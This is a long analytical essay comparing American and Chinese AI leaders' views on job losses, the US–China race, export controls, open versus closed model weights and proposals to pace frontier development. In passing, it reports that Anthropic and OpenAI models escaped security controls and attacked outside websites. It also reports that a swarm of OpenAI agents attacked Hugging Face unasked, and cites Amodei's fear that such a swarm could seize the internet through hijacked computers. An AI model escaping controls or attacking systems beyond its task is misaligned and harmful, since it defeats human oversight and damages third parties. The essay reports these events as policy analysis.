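Most proposals in the first set assume that displaced workers can find other jobs. Wage insurance helps someone whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000, but not someone who can't find work at all. Capital accounts are better suited to Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and the owners of capital receive the difference. Amodei had already suggested taxing AI companies in his November 2025 interview, and conceded the idea might be controversial. Such a tax would cost Anthropic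 money, which makes it a more convincing proposal than advice to retrain.

At Stanford, Altman gave advice for individuals, telling young people to start their careers at a time of great change and to build companies on the new technology. That could suit an ambitious business student, but it offers little to a clerk who loses his job at 55.

Chen said companies should deal with job losses. Geopolitechs' account of his speech does not mention taxes, income support or government employment policy. An American executive therefore asked for far more state action than a Chinese researcher speaking at a state conference, the reverse of what the two countries' political systems might suggest. Chen may have felt it was not his place to tell officials what to do.

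He nearly identified a weakness in his own plan. If profits make it unrealistic to slow AI down, they will also discourage companies from announcing which jobs their products are about to eliminate. Anthropic does publish some information of this kind in its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI. The company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has also publicly contradicted the chief executive's gloomier forecasts.

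### Employment so far

McCrory wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market, Lichtenberg reports. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. It had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities, and said there was no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

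A reassuring result was convenient for a company about to sell shares, but McCrory used official unemployment figures that others can check. If his forecast is right, Amodei's warning can come true only if unemployment reaches 10–20% between mid-2027 and 2030.

However, McCrory found that hiring had weakened for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, the group that Amodei had singled out. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, mostly affecting young and entry-level workers, according to Tencent Tech. That is about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of an American labour force of 170 million. Losses on that scale would barely change the national unemployment rate, but could still matter a great deal to people looking for a first job. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers the evidence mixed on whether generative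 AI is linked to young people's difficulties, IBTimes UK reports.

Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, tracked nearly 22,000 American companies and found that those spending the most on AI had increased their staff by 10.2%. But growing companies have more money to spend on software, so AI may not have caused the growth.

Chen's forecast fits the employment data better than Amodei's so far, because Chen expected AI to do little harm to jobs before about 2030. Almost any forecast that put the harm later would fit just as well.

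## National interest and the US–China race

Sam Altman has been far less reassuring about competition with China than about AI's effect on jobs. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that "there is no third option" besides the United States and its allies shaping the world's AI or authoritarian governments doing so, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024).

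Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries that one of them must win. Chinese executives compare themselves with American rivals, but in 2026 the most candid of them mostly talked about how far behind they were.

### The American argument

The argument is that the United States must stay ahead because AGI would give a country lasting power, China is close to building it, and a Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one.

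Amodei has said the most about power. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", ten million minds that each match a Nobel Prize winner in any field. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said such AI would greatly speed up a nation's economy and science, and could also control drone swarms and analyse intelligence. Shortly before the interview, he warned that China might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*).

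These remarks give more support to the claim that AGI would bring great power than to the claim that the power would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. They point out that losing a race to AGI would be much less frightening if the winner didn't gain such an advantage, because the losers could catch up.

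Altman wrote in 2024 that continued American leadership in AI was "far from guaranteed". The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its R1 model in January 2025. That March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, told the White House science office that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He rated R1's reasoning as at best equal to that of several American models, but worried about how fast DeepSeek was catching up. Amodei thought people were "way overreacting" to R1, but he now counted one Chinese company among the few that could build near-frontier models.

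Altman gave the most detailed reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. He wrote that authoritarian governments would use AI to keep themselves in power, and could force companies to hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons. Amodei said only that he didn't think such governments "would use powerful AI very well".

Lehane went further and called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". The evidence for this was thin, since DeepSeek had grown on Liang's own money. A state investment fund joined its first funding round only in 2026, alongside several private companies. Lehane's argument that Chinese law could require the company to hand over data was stronger.

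OpenAI and Anthropic use the argument to support different policies. Altman called for tighter security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for AI. He wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

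Lehane's letter also made requests that would help OpenAI whether or not China was close. He wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, counting 781 proposed that year, and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. He also proposed sorting countries into three tiers, with the most trusted getting easy access to American AI and China getting none. A company that wanted lighter regulation for ordinary commercial reasons would find the race a convenient argument, though OpenAI's interest in these policies doesn't make the premises false.

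### Amodei's case for chip controls

Amodei wants America to have a lead partly so that its companies have time to be careful. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, each would have good reason to keep pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. But if America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front.

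A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, which is why Amodei prefers export controls. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important".

Amodei did not expect the export controls to stop every chip. He cited an outside estimate, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, that the company had about 50,000 chips of several kinds, and he thought smuggling on that scale was likely. A million chips would be much harder to hide because they would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia objects that the controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Amodei replied that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would be between 2026 and 2030.

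His position has changed little since, though his language has become stronger. In January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an essay published that month and summarised by Semafor, he said that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise hopes for a "commanding lead" that would prevent a neck-and-neck race.

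The weakness of this plan is that a lead over China gives Anthropic no spare time if OpenAI is two months behind. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas nothing comparable can bind both the United States and China. His plan therefore needs domestic regulation as well as export controls, but people often cite the race as a reason not to regulate.

Hassabis's view of the race is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him, Altman and Amodei on how soon AGI might arrive, but cite only Altman and Amodei for the view that democracies must build it first. When Hassabis told Lex Fridman why he would worry about a future without AI, he mentioned climate change and ageing, which threaten every country. His case for building AGI therefore doesn't depend on competition with China. He differs from Altman and Amodei in emphasis, but this doesn't show that he would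 accept a Chinese lead or oppose chip controls.

### Why racing might be a mistake

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even for the likely winner. They first present the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. In their example, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

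The two philosophers object that this leaves out the dangers that racing creates for everyone, including the winner. A rushed system might escape human control, or a country that expected to lose might attack before its rival finished. In their paper, they define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list five kinds of risk that rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

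Suppose these dangers cost each country 2 points when one of them races and 3 points when both do.

| A country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, original example | 3 | 0 |
| Race, original example | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, with added danger | 3 | −2 |
| Race, with added danger | 2 | −1 |

In the original example, racing is always the better choice. With the added danger, a country should do whatever its rival does, whether that is racing or holding back. With these invented numbers, racing is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to race. The argument then depends on what China intends and whether American racing would change those intentions.

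Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing might make sense if an opponent were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. They also doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate others.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers may need advanced models to study, so slowing down could also delay their work. Amodei doubts that the two governments could agree to hold back without overwhelming evidence of danger, and in early 2025 he didn't think such evidence existed. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he thought worth having. By default, he expected both countries to "race to build it as fast as they can".

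Other critics doubt that China is in the same race. ChinaTalk's debate in early 2025 found little sign of a race to AGI in Chinese government policy. Even some Americans who favour a hard line say China is also competing to spread its AI products around the world. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Communist Party was "doubling down on AI diffusion", while Xi Jinping acknowledged a gap at the frontier.

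One reply is that China could reach AGI without a government race, because Liang and other founders want to build it anyway. The state could also take over the effort once AGI looked near. These possibilities make a Chinese AGI programme more plausible. But in the revised example, racing is worthwhile only if the rival is more likely than not to race, and what company founders want is poor evidence of what a government will do.

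### The odds at AGI-Next

In his July 2024 interview with Yu Lili, Liang talked about China's contribution to technology before he talked about how far it was behind the United States. He said that China should gradually become a contributor after decades as a follower. A country can contribute a great deal from second place, and doing so doesn't require another country to lose.

Eighteen months later, the moderator at AGI-Next in Beijing asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) of Alibaba called the question dangerous because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When pressed for a number, he said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic.

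That answer comes from ChinaTalk's translation. Bloomberg reported Lin's estimate as less than 20%, and described the event as a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic with fundamental breakthroughs. The difference is small, but the translation shows that Lin thought his figure was generous.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much as China. He said that OpenAI and others used a great deal of theirs for research into the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. He saw some hope in the shortage, because a company with few chips has to design its software and hardware to work well together, while a company with many can use them wastefully.

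Tang Jie warned that Chinese successes with open models might make people feel that China had overtaken America, when the gap "might still be widening". Most of the best American models are closed, so comparing only open models overstates China's position. He also acknowledged a gap in research between the two countries' company labs, but thought that younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks and that the government could help give them time for real innovation.

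Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He thought the probability that a Chinese company would lead was "quite high", because China had repeatedly copied foreign inventions quickly and then improved on them, as it had with electric vehicles. Bloomberg grouped him with the cautious speakers, which is understandable, since he thought China would need to make advanced chips, develop a stronger market for business software, and produce more people willing to try unproven ideas. When asked which company would probably lead the next big change in method, he chose OpenAI.

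Yao's answers are compatible if he expects OpenAI to invent the next method and a Chinese company to make better use of it. Whether a country is "leading" depends on the definition, since it could have the best products for years without producing the ideas behind them.

### A twentieth of the compute

Liang's comparison in the leaked 2026 transcript sounds more precise than those at AGI-Next. He told investors that DeepSeek was behind America but had used only a twentieth as much computing power. Fan and Li reported that Chinese media seized on his remarks about China's lag and its dependence on Nvidia chips.

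The length of the lag is unclear. In Koutian Wu's translation, a single remark contains three estimates of 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months, and two years. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* uses meeting minutes that put it at 12 to 18 months. It is also unclear in both versions whether the one-twentieth figure refers to one training run or to everything a company owns.

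How impressive the claim is depends on these details. Amodei said in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year. On that trend, matching a two-year-old American model would take about a sixteenth of the original budget, so doing it with a twentieth would be only slightly better than the trend. Matching a one-year-old model would take a quarter of the budget, so a twentieth would be five times better. Cost and computing power aren't quite the same thing, but the comparison shows why the number means little without a date.

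DeepSeek's total stock of chips is also uncertain. According to the minutes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. More than a year earlier, Amodei cited an estimate of 50,000. That estimate included weaker chips, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

Liang hoped to use a larger fraction of America's computing power and shrink DeepSeek's lag behind American labs to between three and six months. If DeepSeek managed that, American labs could no longer spend six months on safety, as Amodei had proposed, and remain ahead.

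He also claimed more broadly that every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications was caused by differences in computing power. He said researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments, so they learn more slowly and fall behind people who are no cleverer. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) therefore presents computing power as the only thing keeping China's top labs from catching up.

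According to the minutes, the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any given piece of text), compared with tens of billions in China's best. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

But computing power doesn't explain everything. Koutian Wu objects that applications also depend on customers' data and trust. Yao thought attitudes to risk mattered more than chips. Tang described the models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot as constantly overtaking one another, even though Alibaba is far richer than the other two. In 2024 Liang himself blamed a lack of confidence and organisation more than a lack of capital.

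Liang's remarks partly support Nvidia's objection to Amodei's case for chip controls. He said that Chinese substitutes would struggle if companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, but that because they couldn't, everyone had to use and improve the domestic ones. However, he also expected shortages of manufacturing capacity to last until about 2028 and perhaps to end by 2031, so the controls could still hold China back during most of the years that Amodei considers critical. Both arguments could be right if the controls slow China down now and strengthen its chip industry later.

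### The distillation accusations

Some Americans offer another explanation for how Chinese labs stay close with so few chips, which is that they copy American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch, but it breaks the rules that American companies set for their customers.

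OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2025, Amodei said he hadn't examined the evidence and couldn't say whether the claim was accurate. He said a distilled model often has stylistic quirks in common with the model it was trained to imitate, and he hoped researchers could use these similarities to build a statistical test for distillation. Some companies already hid their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder.

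The language later became more accusatory. Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that Chinese labs were extracting intellectual property and trade secrets from leading American companies to make up for their "deficit in compute". Anthropic's 2028 scenarios refer to "distillation attacks" and list curbing them, alongside export controls, as a way to keep America ahead. On this view, the two policies belong together because a lab that can copy a model's abilities needs fewer chips to match it.

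The Chinese leaders give a different explanation for how they keep up. Liang credits focus and efficient design, such as the attention mechanism that cut V2's memory use. Lin says scarcity forces engineers to be efficient, and Yao says Chinese teams are quick to reproduce anything that others have shown to work. In these remarks, none of the three responds to the charge of distillation. Yao's description could even include it, though reproducing a published method is ordinary science, unlike training a model on a rival's answers.

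A model could benefit from both efficiency and copying. Distillation can't explain all of DeepSeek's progress, because a new attention mechanism is visible in a model's design and doesn't come from another model's answers. Shared mannerisms are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because the internet contains a lot of text written by American chatbots and a developer may collect some of it by accident. Records of many suspicious requests from particular accounts would be stronger evidence.

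If distillation is important, China is also less likely to overtake America than the race argument suggests, because copying a rival's models helps a lab catch up but does little to help it get ahead.

### Three kinds of appeal

National interest can mean beating a rival, catching up with a leader, or contributing to the world as a nation. Beating a rival means the rival has to lose, whereas someone who talks about catching up wants to close a gap and may not mind if the leader prospers. In an appeal to national contribution, the country gains standing through what it gives to the world.

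| Speaker | Statement | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | There is no third option besides democratic and authoritarian AI | Beating a rival |
| Lehane, 2025 | American-led AI should prevail over AI led by the Communist Party | Beating a rival |
| Amodei, 2025 | A lead over China would leave time for safety | Beating a rival, for the sake of safety |
| Liang, 2024 | China should become a contributor | National contribution |
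| Lin, 2026 | A 20% chance of a Chinese leader is very optimistic | Catching up |
| Tang, 2026 | The gap may be widening | Catching up |
| Tang, 2026 | "We should represent China to push AGI further for the world" | National contribution |
| Yao, 2026 | China has quite a high chance of leading | Catching up, then overtaking |
| Liang, 2026 | DeepSeek should cut its lag to three to six months | Catching up |
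| Liang, 2026 | Chinese companies may challenge OpenAI by accepting less profit | Beating a rival company |
| Yang Zhilin, 2026 | Giving up AGI would limit human civilisation | None of the three |

Tang's call to "represent China", which Bloomberg reported from AGI-Next, is the hardest to classify. It is better read as a call for national contribution, though an American reader might hear a national champion preparing for a contest. Tang had just said that "meaningless internal competition serves no purpose", so he was criticising rivalry among Chinese companies, and he named the world as the beneficiary. Still, national pride is plainly part of his message, and a united Chinese industry would also be a stronger competitor.

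Altman also appealed to contribution in his op-ed. He wanted the American coalition to spread AI's benefits and open up access to it. But he made those benefits depend on defeating the authoritarian alternative, whereas Tang's sentence would make sense even if China had no rival.

Liang's remark about OpenAI shows that Chinese founders sometimes talk about winning. He said that companies content with less would defeat those that wanted more, and he expected China to become the world's largest and cheapest producer of AI. This is competition over price, and OpenAI could lose it without the United States becoming less secure. Lehane would probably disagree, since he wants as much of the world as possible to build on American AI and sees the spread of DeepSeek's models as a gain for the Chinese state.

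## Arguments for open and closed model weights

DeepSeek's models have spread abroad partly because others can download, adapt and sell access to them. When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers have to send their requests to its servers, often through an API, which lets one program use another. The company can then charge for each request, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, which it can't do with a downloaded copy.

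Chinese and American companies have each published the weights of some models and withheld those of others, and several have changed their minds about which to do. The common summary that Chinese models are open and American ones closed fairly described the most talked-about models in early 2025.

### The reasons leaders give

| Speaker | Date | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist | March 2023 | Closed | Mainly competition; safety would matter more later |
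| Amodei | July 2023 | Closed, for large models | Developers lose control of a model once they release it |
| Hassabis | February 2024 | Mixed | Nobody has explained how to stop bad actors using open models |
| Liang | July 2024 | Open | Respect, recruits and a strong technical community |
| Robin Li | July 2024 | Closed | Closed models do best in a competitive market |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2024 | Open | Meta does not make its money by selling access to models |
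| Robin Li | February 2025 | Open | More people adopt open models |
| Altman | August 2025 | Open, for some models | Wide benefit, and a world that builds on American AI |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | Open | Useful to students, phone makers and foreign users |
| Liang | May 2026 | Open | Closing would bring no benefit |

Analysts often suggest that companies also release open weights to force down rivals' prices. These leaders seldom claim this motive, but a founder who had it would gain little by saying so. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article, found no coordinated Chinese strategy to burst the West's AI bubble with cheap models, but said Beijing might eventually pay for one.

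### Liang's case for openness

In July 2024 Yu asked Liang how DeepSeek could protect itself if it gave its inventions away. Liang replied that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only temporary protection, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and the know-how they gained from their work. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, engineers found it rewarding when others followed their ideas, and contributing earned the company respect and made people want to work there. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". When Yu pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later become closed, Liang said DeepSeek would not do the same.

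By May 2026 he had investors to persuade, and his argument had become more commercial. In Koutian Wu's translation of the leaked transcript, he says that even DeepSeek's strongest model may be open, and that he can't see what ByteDance has gained by keeping its model closed. He doesn't worry about competition from other companies running DeepSeek's models, because they find the models hard to run, and even harder to run cheaply. He also says DeepSeek publishes the same model it uses itself.

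Liang told the investors that restraint in general would improve DeepSeek's odds of building AGI. He did not say that releasing the same model DeepSeek itself uses would improve them, but his other remarks could support that argument, since he thinks openness attracts researchers and that DeepSeek will build AGI if its team stays together.

His claim that open weights do not affect revenue is plausible at DeepSeek's current prices. Since R1, the company has released its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially without paying. ChinaTalk infers that DeepSeek earns nothing when a business runs a model on its own machines, and that DeepSeek's corporate revenue must come from API customers.

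Open weights limit what DeepSeek can charge, because other companies can sell the same model. For example, if processing some text costs DeepSeek $1 and an outside company $3, the outsider would lose money by matching a DeepSeek price of $2. But if DeepSeek doubled its price to $4, the outsider could charge $3.50. This conflicts with Liang's claim to the same investors that DeepSeek could double its prices and lose hardly any demand. Closing the weights would remove this limit and benefit DeepSeek, even if Liang doesn't want that benefit. Koutian Wu adds that nobody can know what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models.

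### Other Chinese companies

Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models in August 2023. At AGI-Next in January 2026, Lin Junyang said much of this effort had come about by chance, according to ChinaTalk's translation. His team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments, and he considered it almost unusable. A junior colleague wanted to publish it anyway, because many students lacked the computing power to experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version and needed something smaller to graduate on time. Phone manufacturers then asked for a size in between.

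Alibaba also benefited from outside users, who noticed that when its image model removed a person from a picture, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. Lin said his team would never have thought of this problem on its own, and the team made fixing it the focus of a later version.

Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said at the same event that openness would suit healthcare and finance. Organisations in those fields want to keep sensitive data on their own premises, and he expected them to combine large general models with small specialist ones. Tang Jie warned there that open releases could hide a widening gap with America. He was criticising complacency, not openness, and he reiterated his support for open source in a memo later that year.

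Baidu's Robin Li changed his position more than any other Chinese executive. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference that open models were useful for teaching and research, but that closed ones were the most powerful in a competitive market. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models. Li told investors he had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models could greatly help adoption. Baidu published the weights that June, but in November it offered the more advanced ERNIE 5.0 only through its own services.

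Alibaba has also published the weights of many Qwen models while withholding those of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models of 2025. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship without the weights. The article presents this alongside other companies' efforts to limit hacking. But Alibaba withheld its largest models well before Chinese labs expressed public concern about hacking, so security is unlikely to be the only reason.

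### The American labs

OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and published it later that year. It then offered GPT-3 and its successors only as services. In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4 mainly because of competition, and that safety was not yet as important a reason.

On 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the policy was not the company's highest priority. That July, he delayed the release of an open model to run more safety tests, because published weights cannot be taken back. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be more dangerous in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "high"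 risk level.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes on 5 August 2025. Two days later it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model. A year later, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) still described OpenAI and Anthropic as sellers of closed models facing cheaper open competition from China.

Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models private. Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that a company that controls access to its model can monitor users and change how the model behaves, but loses these abilities once it releases the model. He accepted that smaller open models were useful but worried about what would happen as they grew. In July 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that openness was a "red herring" and that he cared only whether a competing model was good. He argued that open weights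 give customers less than they imagine, because users can't read weights the way programmers read source code, and somebody still has to pay to run a large model. Liang also stresses how hard large models are to run, but he concludes that publishing them is safe for his business.

Hassabis has supported open science, and DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In February 2024 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that supporters of opening everything had not convincingly explained how they would stop criminals or rogue states from using general-purpose systems for harm. He wanted to balance openness against that risk. That month Google began publishing its Gemma models, which are smaller than its flagship Gemini models.

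Some evidence supports the worry about misuse. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. But the hackers might have carried out the attacks with a closed model too, and closed weights do not prevent every accident. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped security controls during the summer and attacked outside websites.

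Other American companies publish weights for business reasons. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to open its Llama models because it didn't sell access to them. A year later, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, citing the safety risks of superintelligence. Nvidia gains from free models because their users need chips. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with developers to expand access to these models.

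### Whether Beijing has restricted releases

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China must encourage open source. Webster warned against reading that line on its own, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance open source with security and control.

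A more concrete proposal followed on 16 October. Under draft export rules, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that met any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

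The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that number of calculations, but four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, already exceeded the parameter limit. The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because ranking organisations use different tests and often disagree.

The draft is less strict on open models than this suggests. It exempts technology that is already public. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says that new open releases would get automatic licences, in effect "immediate approval upon filing". The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal cautions in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies cannot rely on such concessions until the final rules appear.

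Only a registration requirement has taken effect so far. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) described them in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls*.

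Beijing has added paperwork but has not banned open releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could ban them. The draft rules might push companies towards closed models, because a developer would need an export licence to publish a powerful model's weights but not to let foreigners use the model through an API. In the short term, the draft might have the opposite effect, since companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk notes.

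Some companies are trying to release model weights more safely. Zhipu had already delayed GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds, and in late 2026 Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in November that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would become strong enough to do real harm. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training data was cheap and effective but could not eliminate the risk.

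### What predicts a change of policy

Market position predicts these changes better than the stated reasons do. OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek's free model had drawn attention and users. If fear of misuse had determined OpenAI's policy, the company should have become more reluctant to publish weights as its models grew more capable. OpenAI could fairly reply that gpt-oss added little danger because R1 was already available, but it also published a model weaker than the one it was about to sell.

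Baidu followed a similar pattern. Li's original reason for staying closed was that closed models were stronger, so R1 gave him an honest reason to reconsider. But his new reason, that opening the best models helps adoption, does not explain why Baidu then kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Both decisions fit a company that wants users when it is behind and revenue when it has something better to sell.

Yao's remarks at AGI-Next help explain why companies withhold their best models. He said that many American business users would rather pay $200 a month for the strongest model than $20 or $50 for a weaker one, because they don't know which tasks the weaker model will get wrong and have to spend time checking its work. A company with a weaker model therefore gives up less revenue by publishing the weights.

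DeepSeek's openness is harder to explain by market position alone. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have no side business, like Nvidia's chips, that would profit from free models, and considers their chief executives genuinely committed to open source. Alibaba has such a business in cloud computing, yet it has withheld the weights of its flagship model while the three smaller companies continue to publish theirs. Conviction may be part of the reason, but Alibaba can also sell a closed model to its many cloud customers, whereas a start-up may need to give its model away to be noticed.

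Anthropic's policy has been as consistent as DeepSeek's, and it is just as hard to tell whether belief motivates it, because keeping Claude closed protects both the public and Anthropic's revenue. If DeepSeek built the world's best model, that would really test Liang's commitment to open weights, because publishing them would mean giving up the premium Yao described.

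## Calls to slow down and the Chinese response

A company that withholds a model or its weights can still keep building a better one. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing development itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk said they agreed with him. Donald Trump did not, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. As Amodei described it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stressed that companies would not have to halt training or technical progress.

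| Measure | Development | Finished models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Continues more slowly | Companies can release them | Anthropic's two-week wait before a new model helps to build the next |
| Pause | Stops for a time at one or more companies | Companies can release them | OpenAI's halt to some training in September 2026 |
| Moratorium | Stops at every company, under a law or agreement | Depends on the rules | The ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute sought in 2025 |
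| Release delay | Continues at full speed | The company holds them back | Zhipu's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights |

News reports often confuse pacing development with delaying a release. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) first says that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model, and later that it was delaying the model's pretraining, the first stage of training. Starting training later means the lab gets a more capable model later, so Anthropic was pacing development. If it had trained the model on time and kept it in-house, it would only have delayed a release.

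### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which the agents carried out without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said only that this could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen by then.

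He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at the time could not deceive people much or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that researchers could learn far more from current models and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

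His first step was for each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, employee-level access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

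The evaluators matter most, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still backed export controls and also wanted better protection against model theft and distillation.

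### Who agreed, and with what

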